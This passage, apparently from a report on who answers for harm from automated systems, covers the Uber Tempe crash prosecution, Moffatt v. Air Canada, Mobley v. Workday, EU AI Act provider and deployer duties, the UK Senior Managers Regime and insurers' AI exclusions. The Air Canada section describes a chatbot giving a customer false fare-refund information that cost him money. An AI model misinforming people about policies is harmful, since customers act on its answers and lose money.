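The crash happened in Maricopa County, which passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest because it had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was weak or the law didn't cover what the company had done. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

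Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020. The county attorney, Allister Adel, said that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for controlling the vehicle safely, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from the car.

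The defence also disputed what Vasquez was looking at. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), wrote that she was only listening to a television show, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a stream of messages. If they were right, Uber was partly responsible for distracting her. Because she pleaded guilty, their account was never tested at trial.

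WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some of the car division's drivers seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He asked the company to put a second operator back in each car and suggested a much smaller fleet. By Thompson's standard, an executive who had read that email could no longer claim ignorance, although five days was a short time to act. Uber says that cost was not a factor in its decision to use a single operator.

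Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" fits the criminal case well, since prosecutors charged only Vasquez. But Vasquez had more control than the phrase suggests, because she would have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Prosecutors had good grounds to blame her, but they left a lot of the blame unassigned. Uber paid Herzberg's family in a settlement less than two weeks after the crash, which avoided a court ruling on liability (Fortune, 2018). Elish says she is describing perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

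Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could detect the fault only from patients' complaints of pain. Investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one.

Much of the harm that banks and insurers do with AI emerges slowly, so their staff may be less exposed to sudden public blame than a self-driving car's test driver. Patients have sued the insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth over denials, although individual doctors signed the decisions. If a system has no operator, someone else has to take the blame. Nobody was in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned the next month, and the company later dismissed nine other leaders.

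### Air Canada's chatbot

If a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the company that runs the website will probably have to pay. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

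Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640, applied for the discount within a week and was refused. In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still spent the next year arguing that it shouldn't have to pay.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule on its website and that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced those terms.

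Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada's main defence implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another.

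He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (He appears to have made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$20 higher.)

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it relies on ordinary law about misleading customers, so other tribunals could easily reach the same result. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not consider whether a supplier had built it badly. If a supplier did, the airline would have to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, which probably caps the amount owed.

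### When a supplier is liable

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether people can sue the supplier directly. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, and alleges that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

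Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer and so could not be liable under employment law. But the three federal laws he relies on define "employer" to include an employer's agents (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis, finding it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself.

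*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, attributes the ruling partly to the judge's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the agent theory, an employer could blame the software while the supplier argued that it was not the employer. If Mobley wins, employers will still be liable, but applicants will also be able to sue the supplier, which knows far more than the employer about how the software works.

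In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age claim. By early July 2026 she had largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have parts of the case dismissed (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). Lawyers at Duane Morris explained that this ruling dealt mainly with procedure, such as how closely the new claims were connected to California. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday acted as an agent.

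Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm older people. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed. If the court in this case did too, older applicants would lose this kind of claim against employers as well as suppliers.

Air Canada compared its chatbot to an agent to avoid liability, while Mobley argues that Workday is liable because it is an agent. Neither argument depends on how advanced the software is, but Mobley's depends on whether it makes decisions. This gives suppliers a reason to insist in their contracts that a person always decides. A recruiter who clicks through hundreds of recommendations an hour could then take the blame for a choice the software effectively made.

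### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns separate obligations in advance to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the training data and documents that the system meets the Act's requirements | Follows the instructions; banks that score credit and some others also assess the effect on people's rights |
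| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand and override it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| After launch | Monitors the system, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Monitors its use, and stops using it and tells the provider if it seems dangerous |
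| People affected | Gives the deployer the information it needs | Tells people that the system is involved and, in many cases, explains its role if they ask |

A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties. A company that buys a system can also become its provider by selling it under its own name, changing it substantially or using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the full duties of a provider without realising it. Most rules for AI in cars come from separate vehicle legislation.

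Companies do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, which became law through an amendment, the AI Omnibus, that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the duties will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028.

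The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be told when they are talking to a machine, unless it's obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A European airline with a chatbot like Air Canada's would therefore have to make clear that customers are talking to a chatbot, but the Act would not require the chatbot's advice on refunds to be right.

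The EU's AI Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI, then withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty model has suffered neither kind of harm, and will usually have to rely on discrimination, data protection or consumer law.

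### Named executives at British banks

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, a bank records what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area involved, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) describes this as a possible safeguard against firms that pursue growth through AI without enough oversight.

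A case at TSB shows how a regulator can hold an executive personally responsible for a technology failure. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready. A British executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurances too easily could face a similar case.

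AI doesn't fall clearly within one manager's area. The head of lending depends on a lending model's results, the operations chief typically runs the technology, and the chief risk officer oversees the people who check the model. Regulators could pursue any of them, or the senior manager in charge of model risk, depending on what went wrong. This overlap isn't necessarily a weakness, but the managers need to settle beforehand which of them can stop the model.

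The FCA, the conduct regulator, commissioned the Mills Review to consider how AI will change retail finance. The review's July 2026 report did not recommend a new senior manager role. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change the accountability model itself. The review concluded that the model still worked where AI supports people's decisions, but would be harder to apply once systems act with greater autonomy. The FCA would then have to clarify how the regime applies, and firms would need to monitor results continuously instead of relying on a single test.

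It is also unclear how well an executive has to understand an AI system. HCR Law asks in *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* whether it is enough to grasp the general idea of a tool and its features. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. A vague standard could make executives too cautious to approve useful systems. It could also let them say after a system causes harm that they had relied on experts, since relying on experts is often reasonable in a large bank.

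### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Companies usually expect insurance to pay for some of the harm they cause. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so a claim involving it could succeed under ordinary wording. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now removing this ambiguity by explicitly covering AI or, more often, by adding exclusions.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms much of the insurance industry uses, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business causes harm such as injuring someone, damaging property or defaming a competitor in an advertisement. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses".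 The exclusions are aimed at tools such as chatbots, but "responses" is broad, and insurers and customers may well argue over whether it includes a score.

Suppose a chain of hardware shops pays $50,000 a year for an AI assistant. The assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, the fumes damage her lungs, and a court awards her $900,000 against the chain. If the chain's insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the insurer may pay nothing. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, the chain can recover at most $50,000 and must pay the other $850,000 itself. A large chain could manage that, but a single shop might go bankrupt, leaving the injured customer to bear most of the cost unless she could successfully sue the supplier.

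Small firms are also less likely to notice a new AI exclusion in their insurance. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives the hypothetical example of a five-person marketing business that learns of the exclusion only when a competitor sues over an advertisement written with AI. Larger companies have brokers and lawyers to negotiate for them, and they often hold other policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber, professional liability or directors' insurance may still cover some AI losses.

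Nobody yet knows how many policies contain the exclusions. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers' filings were increasing, but that it might not be clear how widely the exclusions were used until customers renewed their policies. The exclusions make little difference to a wrongly refused loan or medical claim, because general liability insurance seldom covered such losses.

An insurer that covers AI has a reason to ask how a company tests it and to charge careless companies more, much as fire insurers ask about sprinklers. Insurers lose that reason when they exclude AI, but a company that has to bear its own losses has more reason to be careful, provided its managers know it is no longer covered.

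### One executive for AI

Some companies try to make it clear who answers for harm by putting one executive in charge of AI. This is attractive because only 15.4% of companies say they can trace an AI system's ethical impacts to someone responsible. Customers and regulators would know whom to ask. The executive would also be responsible for noticing when a fault in the lending model appears in the fraud model too, which the heads of lending and fraud might each miss. In Thompson's terms, the company would have an overseer whom it could blame for failing to fix a known weakness.

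The main objection is that business managers could then disown the risk. A head of lending who earns a bonus for new loans could press for a quick launch and, when the model fails, point out that the AI executive approved it. Banks' three lines of defence are meant to prevent this by leaving the risk with the business that takes it. The AI executive also can't know every system well. Spending an hour a month on each of 300 systems would take 300 hours, nearly twice a full-time job.

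An executive with the title but no power to delay a launch would, like the operator in Tempe, be blamed for a system that other people controlled. Thompson's condition of independence matters here too, because an AI executive whose bonus depends on the number of systems in use has a reason to promote AI instead of overseeing it.

The proposal works much better if the two executives answer for different things. The head of lending should answer for every refusal, including those that a model recommends, because lending is that person's job whatever tools the bank uses. The AI executive should answer for keeping the AI register complete, having people outside the lending team test the model, and making sure that a fault in one department leads to checks in the others. The PRA's rules on model risk already divide the work roughly like this, with one senior manager responsible for the framework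 while other executives remain responsible for their own areas.

A smaller company may not be able to afford a separate AI executive, but its register can still list, beside each system, the names of the business manager and a second person who can stop it. Both should sign before launch. The manager then can't claim later that the system belonged to the technology department, and the second person has evidence that they had the authority to object.
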